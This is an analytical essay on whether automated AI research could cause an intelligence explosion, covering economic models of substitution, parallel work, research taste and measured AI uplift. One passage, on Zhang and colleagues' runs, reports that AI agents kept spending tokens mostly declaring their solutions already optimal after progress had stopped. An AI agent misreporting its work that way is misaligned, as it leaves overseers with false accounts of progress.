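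| Change to the baseline | r_C |
|---|---|
| None | 3.45 |
| Horizon doubles every 196 days | 2.31 |
| k = 0.52 | 1.37 |
| σ = 0 | 1.35 |
| k = 0.52 and σ = 0 | 0.53 |

No single change in the table brings r_C below 1, but two unfavourable values together do. The value of σ is especially uncertain. Tadepalli found no estimate of how well AI labour can replace human labour across research tasks, so he borrowed 0.61 from a model of the whole economy, where it draws on the relation between capital and labour.

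Data from Anthropic allow a more direct check. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites the company's figure for the share of research and development work that AI systems complete with only high-level human supervision. That share rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026, so the share needing more human involvement fell from 99% to 74%. This is a rate of decline of 0.70 log points a year, while Tadepalli's values of k and horizon growth imply a decline of 2.5 log points a year.

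Using the slower rate with his other baseline values gives an r_C of about 0.95. The evidence against his estimate is weak because it covers only five months at one company and leaves out work that AI can do under closer supervision. The proportional decline also speeds up as the human share shrinks, so another rise of 25 percentage points over the next five months would imply an r_C of about 1.35. Still, on this evidence the capability condition looks less secure than the baseline of 3.45 suggests.

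According to Tadepalli, Anthropic sorted its model research into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it, but published only the totals. The full list would let others measure the automated share without assuming anything about task length.

### Quality within a task

Counting tasks only partly solves the problem of the students. Within each task, Tadepalli still treats quality and cost as interchangeable, so an AI system that does a task superbly counts the same as one that does it adequately at a much lower price. He accepts that his own criticism applies here, but finds the assumption more plausible for a single task than for research as a whole.

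That is reasonable for a task like cleaning data, where several adequate workers can replace an excellent one. It is less reasonable for choosing a research direction, which is also a task, because a thousand mediocre choices may not include a good one. Tadepalli's model would treat AI systems that chose much better than any person only as more efficient at that task. He notes that the model therefore leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research judgement.

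Improvements in quality are also hard to convert into efficiency. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people spent eight hours speeding up a program that fine-tunes a model, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 matched the others' eight-hour results in about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. In Tadepalli's terms, this is a gain in efficiency because the task is the same. But the speed-up is measured in human working time, whereas r_E requires AI output per unit of inference compute, and a better model may use more compute.

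The model also has no experiment compute. If labour cannot easily replace experiments, both conditions could hold and progress could still slow down.

### The same reasoning for other sciences

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones, who helped develop the 2019 model, applies a similar analysis to any field of research. He considers a team with a fixed budget for human labour and machines, including AI, at given prices. The effect of AI depends on the share of tasks that machines can do, how productive they are at those tasks, and how much low productivity at some tasks limits the team's total output.

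Jones uses this model to study how much greater intelligence speeds up work, which Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called the "marginal returns to intelligence". If machines become 1% more productive at the tasks they already do, the pace of progress rises by 1% multiplied by machines' share of research spending. People account for about two thirds of spending on American research and development, so the gain is about 0.33%. Larger improvements bring less than proportional gains, because the team shifts money away from tasks that have become cheap.

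Even unlimited productivity has a limited effect:

highest possible rise in pace = (share of spending on tasks AI leaves unchanged)^(−1/(1−σ))

The exponent is the same as in Tadepalli's ceiling, −2 at a σ of 0.5. If AI made all machine tasks free, the two thirds of spending that goes to people would remain, and progress would be 2.25 times as fast. But much of the other third pays for buildings, materials and instruments such as telescopes. If AI could make only half of those non-human tasks free, five sixths of spending would remain, and progress would be only 1.44 times as fast.

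Taking over human tasks has a much larger effect. Here are the highest possible increases in pace if AI does its tasks at no cost:

| Share of human tasks AI takes over | AI improves all machine tasks | AI improves half of machine tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25-fold | 1.44-fold |
| 25% | 4-fold | 2.25-fold |
| 50% | 9-fold | 4-fold |
| 90% | 225-fold | 18-fold |
| All | No limit | 36-fold |

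A tenfold acceleration would produce a century of progress in a decade if it lasted. It requires AI to take over at least 53% of human research tasks in the more favourable column and 78% in the other. A field can therefore gain more from AI that does most of its tasks adequately than from AI that does a few very well. AlphaFold predicts protein structures far better than earlier methods, but Jones argues that this has not greatly accelerated drug design as a whole, because many other steps remain.

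Automation alone does not always speed up progress in his model either. If machines are only slightly more cost-effective than people, using them for every remaining task saves almost nothing.

### Fields limited by physical work

Mathematics and software design consist mostly of thinking, so Jones expects very capable AI to speed them up enormously. In drug development and particle physics, experiments take a large share of the effort. Suppose physical equipment and materials account for a third of a field's spending and AI cannot improve them. At a σ of 0.5, progress can become at most nine times as fast, even if AI does all the human work for free.

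Part of that ninefold gain comes from spending the researchers' former salaries on equipment, which triples the amount the field can buy. If the supply of equipment is fixed, the maximum gain falls to threefold. Particle accelerators and clinical trials take years to build or run, so the lower figure is probably more accurate at first.

These ceilings depend heavily on σ. Jones draws on his 2019 study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which covered hundreds of scientific and technological fields. They found that inputs held each other back in every field, with a typical σ of about 0.5. But they estimated σ from differences between the people on research teams, not from changes in machines, so the figure may not apply to AI. If σ were 0.61, the ninefold ceiling would be about 17-fold.

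Jones suggests measuring the relevant quantities for each field. The PaperBench benchmark divides the replication of 20 machine learning papers into 8,316 small tasks. The best AI system in the original test could do 21% of them, which gives a direct estimate of the automated share for that kind of work. Researchers could also estimate σ by varying how much labour or AI goes into each task and observing how the final result changes.

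Faster progress in a few fields may also have a limited effect on the economy. Productivity depends on many products and services, and slow improvement in some of them holds back the total, just as slow tasks hold back a research project. Jones therefore doubts that AI will make economic growth ten times faster unless it can take over most tasks in most fields. He adds that a much smaller acceleration would still matter. Over 150 years, growth of 1.8% a year raises living standards about 15-fold, while growth of 2.6% raises them almost 50-fold.

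## How many copies can usefully work at once

In Tadepalli's model, it becomes correct to simply add up researchers once AI can do nearly every research task. A thousand copies of one AI researcher then count as a thousand researchers, provided they can all do useful work at the same time.

### Whether copies count in full

The philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson make this assumption explicit in *Rebooting the Singularity*, a defence of the idea that AI research could accelerate itself. Their parameter γ describes how AI research labour scales with effective compute. They set it to about 1, so twice the effective compute gives about twice the labour. If γ were 0.8, a 25-fold rise in effective compute would give only about 13 times as much labour.

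When r is near 1, a γ slightly below 1 can keep progress from accelerating. Suppose that AI does all the research and that its labour is proportional to effective compute raised to the power γ. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(γλ − β), so progress accelerates only if γ · r is above 1. With Tadepalli's r of 1.07, γ has to be above 0.93. Because γ and λ appear in the equation only as a product, a forecaster who lowers both to account for AI systems repeating each other's work counts that effect twice.

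One reader objected that a second copy of an AI system is just a clone of the first, whereas a second person hired brings different ideas, training and background. The reader also pointed to OpenAI's results, in which steady gains in accuracy required exponential increases in computing power.

Kirk-Giannini replied that extra copies would work on other tasks, not try to do one task more accurately. He imagined a machine that could duplicate Ava, a talented researcher at a leading AI company. As a company hires more engineers from a limited pool of talent, its recruits get weaker on average. But the copies of Ava would all be as able as she is, and could retrain and come up with new ideas as other engineers do. He accepted that the definition of γ does not guarantee that it equals 1, but was confident that it is close to 1.

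The reader agreed that a few copies of Ava would raise output roughly in proportion, but expected diminishing returns after that. In a company staffed entirely by Avas, everyone would have the same blind spots, so nobody would notice them. The reader also doubted that the number of completed tasks is the right measure, because asking five AI systems for research ideas may not produce ideas that are five times as good.

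Ekerdt and Wu's findings support Kirk-Giannini's point about hiring, but they do not show that γ is near 1. γ depends on how much the thousandth copy adds compared with the first copy, so copies could be better than recruits at every staff size and γ could still be well below 1.

Today's AI systems seem to think alike. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments on groups of Claude agents. According to a Chinese account of the work, 冷眸's *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (2026), agents built on the same model vary little in behaviour and tend to make the same key decisions.

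### A ceiling on useful research

MacAskill and Moorhouse considered a logarithmic alternative from the economist Phil Trammell, who has since proposed a stricter limit. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) summarises the argument of his longer paper, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*.

He starts from a difference between making goods and making discoveries. A manufacturer with twice the workers, machines and land can at least do everything twice and sell twice as much. Two research teams can also do the same work twice, but a second copy of the same discovery is worth almost nothing. Extra researchers therefore help only if someone can divide the research into different useful tasks, have people or AI systems do them at the same time, and combine the results. Trammell calls the means of doing this "parallelization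 technology". One example is the software with which Anthropic coordinates teams of agents. His definition of effective research input is:

R = the smaller of (raw research input) and (the input that current parallelization technology can absorb)

The duplication penalty λ also discounts parallel work, but adding researchers still always speeds up progress. With λ at 0.75, 10,000 times as many researchers make progress 1,000 times faster, and a laboratory that can run enough copies can reach any pace. But if current technology can absorb only four times today's input, progress at the same λ can be at most 2.8 times faster, even with a billion copies.

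Trammell illustrates the ceiling with engineers trying to double the productivity of a factory that makes robots. They have to find possible improvements, carry them out and test them, probably over several rounds. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could do this in ten minutes. The ceiling can rise only as technology improves. For example, an accurate simulator of the production line would let the engineers test many changes at once, and better robots might one day rebuild the factory much faster.

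This ceiling is separate from the limits studied by Whitfill and Wu and by Tadepalli. Plentiful chips would end a shortage of experiment compute, and AI that could do every task would end a shortage of human labour for the remaining tasks, but the robot factory would still need its rounds of testing.

Trammell argues that a laboratory could not avoid the rounds by trying everything at once, because there are too many possibilities. A model with 10 trillion one-bit parameters has 2^(10 trillion) possible settings. With today's technology, a device that stored them all would be so large that light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross it. Researchers therefore have to choose what to try, and good choices depend on earlier results.

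### Faster researchers or more of them

Training runs and experiments contain computations that have to wait for earlier ones. More chips let a laboratory run more experiments at once, but each experiment finishes sooner only if the technology gets faster, for example through faster chips. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) draws on Amdahl's law, an older result about how the share of a computer's work that must happen in sequence limits the gain from parallel work.

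Suppose a project takes one researcher 100 days. Coding and analysis take 60 days, and any number of researchers can share that work. Another 20 days go into deciding what to do next, and each decision depends on the last result. Training runs take the remaining 20 days.

| Researchers on the project | Days needed | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| One | 100 | – |
| 30 at normal speed | 42 | 2.4-fold |
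| One, thinking 30 times as fast | 22.7 | 4.4-fold |
| 30, each thinking 30 times as fast | 20.7 | 4.8-fold |
| The same 30, with training runs twice as fast | 10.7 | 9.3-fold |

One fast researcher supplies as many researcher-equivalents as 30 ordinary ones but finishes in about half the time. Davidson and Houlden's model also favours faster thinking over extra researchers, but it has no equivalent of the 20 days of training runs, so speeding up thinking further would keep raising the pace of research.

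A larger staff can also take on more projects instead of finishing one sooner. For this point, *The Novelty Bottleneck* cites Gustafson's law, which is about enlarging the problem instead of shortening the calculation. Thirty researchers could run 30 separate projects and finish all of them in 100 days. This is a 30-fold gain for a laboratory with many independent questions, but the gain is much smaller if each project needs the result of the one before.

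Coordination also limits how many copies can usefully work at once. A million AI researchers are useful only if they can avoid overlapping plans, learn from each other's results, spread out over promising directions and combine their work. According to Brooks's law, from software engineering, communication overhead grows with the square of team size.

### When the ceiling prevents an explosion

If parallelization technology never improved, automating research would bring a single jump in the pace of progress and no lasting acceleration. It does improve, partly through research, so Trammell distinguishes cases by how fast it does so:

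| Improvement in parallelization technology | Effect of automating research |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as research input | The same explosion as without a ceiling |
| Slower than research input but faster than the technological frontier | A slower explosion |
| Just enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | Possibly a higher growth rate, but no indefinite acceleration |

The Jones equation gives the boundary between a slower explosion and none. Suppose the ceiling rises in proportion to A^κ and AI labour has already reached it. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(κλ − β), so progress accelerates only if κ · r is above 1, the same form as the condition for γ. In percentage terms, the ceiling must rise more than half as fast as software efficiency if r is 2, and more than 83% as fast at Davidson and Houlden's median r of 1.2. With r this close to 1, even a modest lag in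 parallelization technology rules out a slower explosion.

When r is below 1, software cannot explode on fixed hardware, with or without a ceiling. Past growth rates can therefore still be evidence against an explosion, but in Trammell's model they are no longer enough to show that one would happen. He thinks a lack of researchers has usually held technology back more than a lack of ways to use them. If he is right, estimates of r come from a period when the ceiling hardly mattered, so they contain little information about where it is.

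Suppose the example laboratory's current methods can absorb the work of at most 8,000 researcher-equivalents, counting people and AI systems together. At the start of the year R is 2,000, so the limit has no effect. As AI work grows 25-fold over the year, the total reaches 8,000 after about seven months, and any work added after that is wasted. R rises 4-fold instead of 13-fold, and with λ at 0.75 the pace of progress rises 2.8-fold instead of 6.8-fold.

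Gundlach and colleagues' estimate implies slower, 8-fold growth in AI work. With that growth, R would have reached 9,000 without a ceiling, so the ceiling lowers its rise only from 4.5-fold to 4-fold. A ceiling has the largest effect on forecasts with the fastest growth in copies.

It also matters whether the ceiling limits the amount of work or the number of workers. The 25,000 researcher-equivalents could be 25,000 copies at human speed or 2,500 copies that think ten times as fast. With the faster copies, only 3,500 researchers, human and AI, have to coordinate. If the laboratory's methods can handle 8,000 workers at once, the laboratory stays below the limit, although its training runs still take as long as before.

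### What the argument concedes

Trammell still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion. He argues mainly that the usual evidence for this explosion and its timing is incomplete. He also lists several ways AI research could avoid the limits on human teams.

AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate. New copies can start with the same knowledge and view of a project, without years of education or on-the-job training, and they can share code and experiment logs. Trammell expects this to raise the ceiling a great deal, but only once. A fast-growing population of copies could later reach the higher ceiling too. One reader expected that, in the long run, AI systems that can exchange their internal states directly would remove most of the coordination problem, leaving serial experiments as the main limit.

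Each AI researcher could also get better at judging which ideas to pursue, and do so far faster than people do. This would raise the value of the work without adding more researchers to coordinate. AI systems also presumably won't leave to found competing companies, and some economic models suggest that the absence of such departures would speed up technological progress considerably.

Trammell agrees with Kirk-Giannini's critic about the diversity of today's systems. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. But developers can change an artificial neural network much more easily than anyone can change a brain, so he expects further training to eventually make teams of AI systems more diverse than human teams. The shared blind spots of copies are therefore a stronger reason to doubt a γ of 1 for the next few years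 than for later decades.

### Experiments with more agents on one problem

Few studies vary the number of AI agents on the same research problem, and most use fewer than 20. *Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) is one of the most informative. In it, an AI "Advisor" assigned work to 1, 3, 7 or 15 AI workers, all running OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Every team had the same total token budget, so larger teams had fewer tokens per worker. One task was to rewrite a program to run in fewer processor cycles. Four others were large software projects, such as translating the version-control program Git into another programming language.

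| Workers | Hours on the cycle task | Final cycles (lower is better) | Average hours on software projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.1 | 1,109 | 62.1 |
| 3 | 39.0 | 1,112 | 22.6 |
| 7 | 18.3 | 1,113 | 14.4 |
| 15 | 14.8 | 1,107 | 8.5 |

On the cycle task, all four teams ended with almost the same result, so the hours measure how much time the extra workers saved. Seven workers were 5.4 times as fast as one, but going from 7 to 15 cut the time by only another fifth. A constant λ would have given a much larger saving, so the speedup seems to be approaching a ceiling. On the software projects, 15 workers took 41% less time than seven, so the speedup did not level off there. But the teams' scores differed on these projects, with three workers doing best on one, seven on two and a single worker on the fourth. Most configurations ran only once, and the hours also include system delays, so none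 of these differences is firmly established.

Across the whole range, 15 workers were 6.6 to 7.3 times as fast as one, which corresponds to a λ of 0.70 to 0.73. That is close to the 0.75 that MacAskill and Moorhouse use, but forecasts apply such values to increases in labour of several hundredfold or more.

Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a model to work as an organisation, in which a "CEO" agent hires specialists who communicate through a message board. All of them are copies of one model. The results depended heavily on the task:

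| Test | No hires | Up to 2 | Up to 4 | Up to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional work (JobBench) | 21.4% | 30.3% | 34.2% | 37.0% |
| Advanced mathematical proofs | 23.8% | 43.7% | 45.2% | 39.0% |
| Hard software problems | 27.5% | 35.3% | 29.4% | 23.5% |
| Research and engineering, up to 12 hours | 18.5% | 19.2% | 19.9% | 18.1% |

Part of any gain comes from using more computing power. Zarov and colleagues therefore made a single agent keep working until it had written as many tokens as the eight-hire organisation. On the tests where the organisation had beaten an ordinary single agent, the longer run recovered about four fifths of the gain. Eight agents working separately, with another copy picking the best answer, scored about as well on average.

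The organisation's main advantage was speed. By a calculation that excludes model-serving delays, it needed about a third as much time as the single agent with the same number of tokens, and a little over half as much as the separate agents. A threefold speedup from nine agents corresponds to a λ of about 0.5.

### How organisation moves the limit

Zarov and colleagues also measured how much working time went into coordination on long projects. It rose from 12% with one specialist to 30% with eight. They compared this with two simple models, in which n is the number of agents and c is the share of an agent's time that each line of communication takes:

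everyone talks to everyone: share of time = c · (n − 1)

reporting through a hierarchy: share of time = 2c · (n − 1)/n

If c is 12%, nine agents who all talk to each other would spend 96% of their time on coordination, and adding a tenth agent would leave no time for work. In a hierarchy, nine agents would spend 21% of their time on coordination, and the share would never exceed 24%, however large the organisation. The measured 30% is much closer to the hierarchy's 21% than to 96%.

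So communication time alone need not impose a ceiling if agents organise themselves well, but the organisations' output still grew slowly. The amount of code they wrote rose with the number of specialists to the power 0.41, so eight specialists wrote about 2.3 times as much as one. The exponent was 0.66 on open-ended projects and 0.31 on those with a fixed specification, where there is less for an extra agent to do. Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, and leaving the CEO out of the count understates the exponents. Still, the difference between project types suggests that the ceiling for a laboratory depends on how many distinct approaches its problems allow.

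Without good assignments, agents repeat each other's work. In one run of an earlier system, Zhang and colleagues found two agents building the same feature from the same starting point and getting the same score. The agents overlapped again on the next feature, even though one had posted a note claiming it. In another run, the last improvement came after 231 million tokens, but the agents went on to use a billion, mostly declaring that their solutions were already optimal.

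Better coordination takes little compute by comparison. The Advisor used at most about 0.5% of all tokens, and when Zhang and colleagues took away its assignments, progress over the next 100 million tokens fell by 10% to 46% on the cycle task and by 53% to 84% on a software project. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) reports a similar benefit from specialised roles and shared experience, which produced GPU programs with 1.9% to 27.5% lower latency than separate exploration did. These are improvements in parallelization technology in Trammell's sense, and small research teams made them within a few months. No experiment has measured whether such gains continue fast enough to keep κ · r above 1.

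Other comparisons are less encouraging:

- Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) tested GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on building software, alone and in teams, at two levels of reasoning effort. Teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much, and the difference in score was statistically significant in only one of the four comparisons.
- In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), teams had the same computing budget as a single agent. On a web research test, agents that worked independently did 35% worse than the single agent, while better coordinated teams did slightly better than it.
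- *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) reports that doubling a group from 10 to 20 agents cut efficiency per agent from 95% to 30% for GPT-5-mini and from 45% to 18% for o3, both older models. Total output generally still rose for the competent models.
- *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) describes efficiency per agent that first rises with the size of the group and then falls.

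Larger groups can work well when the problem is easy to split. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source programs. 冷眸 reports that they found 266 flaws using about 27 million output tokens, while agents working separately found 21 using about 6.5 million. About half of the flaws the group found were in code that the separate agents had not been asked to search. Within the same code, both methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw, so coordination helped mainly by sending agents to new code. When tasks depended on each other, adding agents did not necessarily help, and some groups avoided conflict by dividing the work so completely that they stopped cooperating.

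The largest group of agents on record is OpenAI's. Zarov and colleagues report that about 10,000 agents worked at once in the group that produced the final proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. This shows that a company can put that many agents on one problem and succeed, but without a comparison with 1,000 agents, it does not show how much the other 9,000 added.

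Company-wide figures cannot show how many copies can usefully work at once either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports no sustained doubling of the company's pace of development due to AI. But Anthropic also judges the model far from able to replace its researchers, and that alone could explain the result.

### A test on training efficiency

Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents one well-defined problem, such as making the small language model NanoGPT train more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. The results would show the group size at which extra agents mostly repeat work or get in each other's way. Repeating the test with better coordination software would show how far that point moves, which is needed to tell his cases apart.

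The test has to separate the limits of parallel work from the growing difficulty of finding improvements. If 100 agents get further than 10, they have used up the easier improvements, so their progress slows for reasons unrelated to the size of the group. One solution is to start every group from the same code and compare how long each takes to cut training time to the same target. All groups then face the same difficulty, so the speed-up per added agent measures only the effect of parallel work. Experiment compute would need to grow with the number of agents, or a shortage of chips would also slow the larger groups.

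Laboratories already have much of what they need to test how many copies can usefully work at once. METR (2026) used a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a public competition to train NanoGPT quickly, when it evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before release. That evaluation measured how capable Opus 5.5 was, but a laboratory could run the same task with 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 copies.

Trammell's paper also suggests a cheaper study, using the history of improvements to NanoGPT. If most of the improvements work independently, researchers could have found them at the same time, and the ceiling on how many copies can usefully work at once is probably high. If many of them help only in combination with earlier ones, researchers probably had to find them in order, and more copies would have saved little time.

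## Splitting research into coding, judgement and experiments: the AI Futures Model

A laboratory can also speed up its research by choosing better experiments, without adding researchers or chips. The AI Futures Model counts this skill separately from coding. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, released the model in December 2025. It replaced the model behind *AI 2027*, the group's scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence within a year.

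### How the model builds research effort

The model divides AI research into coding, experiment compute and "research taste", which is skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. In symbols, the structure in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) is:

N = f(L, E)

R = T · N

Coding labour L and experiment compute E together determine N, the number of experiments the laboratory completes in a given time. Research taste T is the value gained per experiment. Research input R then improves the software, and as in the Jones equation, each further improvement requires more research input.

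Coding labour combines people and AI agents across coding tasks of varying difficulty. As models improve, the share of tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve. Three numbers determine the curve: how much AI speeds up coding today, how widely the tasks vary in difficulty, and how capable AI must be before a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than its AI coding tools. An AI system at that level is an Automated Coder. A later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, also matches the best human researcher's taste and makes human researchers unnecessary.

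The group's forecasters each choose their own values. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) published theirs in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, in August. These are Daniel Kokotajlo's medians:

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Present coding uplift | 2 | Judgement, informed by surveys and a trial |
| Time for uplift minus one to double | 5 months | Staff surveys, lengthened by judgement |
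| Coding uplift from an Automated Coder | 20 | Judgement (the full model's median is 32) |
| Value per experiment, best researcher relative to the median one | 4 | Judgement |
| Growth of the Epoch Capabilities Index | 15 points a year | Measured |

Uplift is the factor by which AI assistance raises the speed or output of human work, so an uplift of 1 means no help. Another parameter sets how quickly AI taste improves as models advance. Kokotajlo estimates it at 3, Halstead at 2.69 and Lifland at 2.3. Lifland raised his estimate from 2.1 after seeing early results from a P-Zero Research test in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on tasks with checkable results. The measured inputs are rough too, and as of August the group had not updated some of them since December.

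Taste has a large effect because it multiplies everything else. Suppose the AI systems in the example laboratory only write code, so that the 13-fold rise in labour is all in coding. With a λ of 0.75 for parallel work, this is equivalent to the staff working 6.8 times as fast. If experiment compute is fixed and labour has an exponent of 0.55, a value discussed below, the laboratory completes 2.9 times as many experiments. If AI systems also took over the choice of every experiment from a median researcher, and chose as well as the best researcher, the value per experiment would rise fourfold and R would be 11.5 times its starting level. Getting the same fourfold gain from coding alone would take 29 times as much coding labour.

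Better taste can also produce a software explosion without further gains in coding or chips. If T grows in proportion to A^m and N stays fixed, the Jones equation gives a growth rate of A proportional to A^(λm − β). Progress accelerates if m · r is above 1, meaning that taste improves fast enough to outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. Davidson and Houlden instead based their forecast mainly on the cost of reaching a given level of AI performance. The December model's emphasis on taste seems right for a laboratory short of chips, but m is much harder to measure than the cost of running a model.

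### From faster coding to faster progress

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), in a note for METR with which some of his colleagues disagree, worked out what this implies for research. He assumed that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, that AI speeds up nothing else, and that a researcher's output is:

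output = (code)^0.5 × (everything else)^0.5

Eight times as much code then multiplies output by the square root of 8, or about 2.83. Output grows less than the amount of code because thinking, writing and talking to colleagues take as long as before.

Experiment compute holds it back again. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, proposes a simpler version of the AI Futures Model with no separate term for taste:

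pace of software research = (labour speed)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

Labour speed is how many times faster the whole staff works. With experiment compute unchanged, a labour speed of 2.83 makes algorithmic progress 1.77 times faster. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and the other third to larger training runs, which faster researchers do not speed up. Overall AI progress is therefore 2/3 × 1.77 + 1/3, or about 1.5, times faster.

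Greenblatt chose the exponents by judgement and considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 for labour at least somewhat plausible. The range matters a great deal. If a company's staff worked four times as fast, the results would be:

| Exponent on labour | Pace of software research | Pace of AI progress | Labour speed needed to double AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5-fold | 1.3-fold | 21-fold |
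| 0.55 | 2.1-fold | 1.8-fold | 5.3-fold |
| 0.7 | 2.6-fold | 2.1-fold | 3.7-fold |

As Greenblatt understands the AI Futures Model, doubling AI progress would require labour to be about eight times as fast, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.44. In April 2026 Anthropic estimated that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it was then seeing, which was about 4. That corresponds to an exponent of 0.25, below Greenblatt's whole range, and Anthropic did not publish the reasoning behind its estimate.

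A constant exponent is also only an approximation. In the AI Futures Model, further gains in coding matter less and less as experiments become the limiting input, as happens when σ is below 1.

### Four meanings of a speed-up

Kwa's example contains several different speed-ups, which measure the time AI saves on a task, the output of each worker, the number of extra researchers AI is equivalent to, and the pace of progress. People regularly report one as if it were another.

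Even the time saved depends on which tasks one counts. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) show in *Formal Uplift* that:

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

Uplift on old tasks measures how much AI speeds up last year's work. It understates AI's value because people shift their time towards tasks that AI speeds up. Uplift on new tasks compares the time this week's work took with the time it would have taken without AI, which overstates the value because much of that work was not worth doing by hand. Cunningham and Whitfill call the extreme cases "Cadillac tasks". Kwa's examples from METR include a tool for diagramming the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redoing a project's entire statistical method for one check.

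Suppose a staff of 1,000 spends half its time coding and AI makes coding eight times as fast. With Kwa's formula, the staff still spends half its time coding and produces eight times as much code. The speed-up is then any of the following:

| What someone might ask | Answer |
|---|---|
| How much faster is a coding task? | 8-fold |
| How much faster could you do your old work? | 1.8-fold |
| How much more valuable is each person's output? | 2.8-fold |
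| How much longer would this week's work take without AI? | 4.5-fold |
| How large a staff without AI would achieve as much? | 4-fold |
| How much faster is software research? | 1.8-fold |
| How much faster is AI progress? | 1.5-fold |

The figure for old work comes from dividing the coding half of the week by 8, which leaves 56% of the original hours. For this week's work, the coding half would take eight times as long, or four weeks, and the rest would still take half a week.

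The staff figure depends on how much is lost when people work in parallel. If λ is 0.75, quadrupling the staff has the same effect as making everyone 2.8 times as fast, so AI is equivalent to 3,000 extra researchers. Greenblatt calls the staff multiplier "parallel" labour acceleration and the speed multiplier "serial" labour acceleration. A researcher who says that AI makes her 4.5 times as fast and an executive who says that progress is 1.5 times as fast may therefore be describing the same laboratory.

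### What the trials and surveys found

In early 2025, METR ran a trial that randomly assigned whether open-source software developers could use AI on each issue. AI slowed the developers down by about 20%, though they thought it had sped them up by about as much. According to the AI Futures Project, a later METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2. Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the project, treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound.

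Surveys give higher figures. Respondents to METR's (2026) survey estimated separately how much AI raised their speed and the value of their work. Kwa puts the average self-reported uplift at around 2.

Anthropic's April 2026 staff survey produced a geometric mean of 4 for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company was then using internally. In a survey about Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, the median had been 1.25. The two surveys are hard to compare because one figure is a geometric mean and the other is the median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool.

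Greenblatt complained that Anthropic had published almost nothing about the April survey, not even the question. He guessed, with low confidence, that AI made the company's staff about 1.55 times as fast overall and about 1.75 times as fast at research engineering. In August, Kokotajlo used a later private estimate of 1.7 for all AI research labour. By Greenblatt's formula, a labour uplift of 1.7 speeds up AI progress by a factor of only about 1.2.

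Kwa's estimate from code output falls between these figures. With eight times as much code, uplift stays within 3% of 2.83 for any σ from 0.5 to 2, so the estimate hardly depends on how well coding can replace other research work. If AI speeds up routine code more than important code, uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5.

He is less sure that eight times as many lines means eight times as much useful code. In METR's early trial, ten developers completed issues both with and without AI. They wrote about 1.8 times as many lines per issue with AI, though the data are consistent with anything from 1.2 to 2.6. If Anthropic's code is inflated by the same factor, uplift is about 2. A 1.3-fold speed-up on everything except code would instead raise the original estimate from 2.8 to 3.2.

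Records of completed work are even harder to convert into uplift. By Favaro and Wright's breakdown, AI systems did 26% of Anthropic's research work with only high-level supervision. If that 26% took no human time and AI helped with nothing else, the company could do its old work 1.35 times as fast. But AI also helps with much of the other 74%, and the published totals do not show how much it helps.

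OpenAI's 2026 figures have a similar limitation. OpenAI estimates that agents do about three workdays of work for each workday of the person supervising them, after spending on the computing power that runs the agents rose roughly 40-fold. More than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to intervene. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than these measures.

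### Why the figures disagree

Some of the gap comes from who chooses to take part. METR believes that its estimate of 1.04 to 1.2 is too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it. Kwa notes that this reluctance eventually made such a trial impossible, which removed the best method of measuring how much AI helps.

The definition of the task probably matters more. A developer in a trial has to complete the assigned issue, so the trial comes close to measuring uplift on old tasks. A survey respondent tends to think of the past week, which already includes new tasks introduced by the use of AI. In the worked example, the two methods give 1.8 and 4.5, though neither contains an error.

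People also misjudge their own speed. The developers in the 2025 trial overestimated theirs by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor, their estimate of 4 would become 2.7, close to Kwa's, though some of the developers' error came from inexperience with AI. METR (2026) criticised the survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic's survey about Claude Opus 4.6 had 16 respondents, whose estimates ranged from a 30% gain to a 700% gain.

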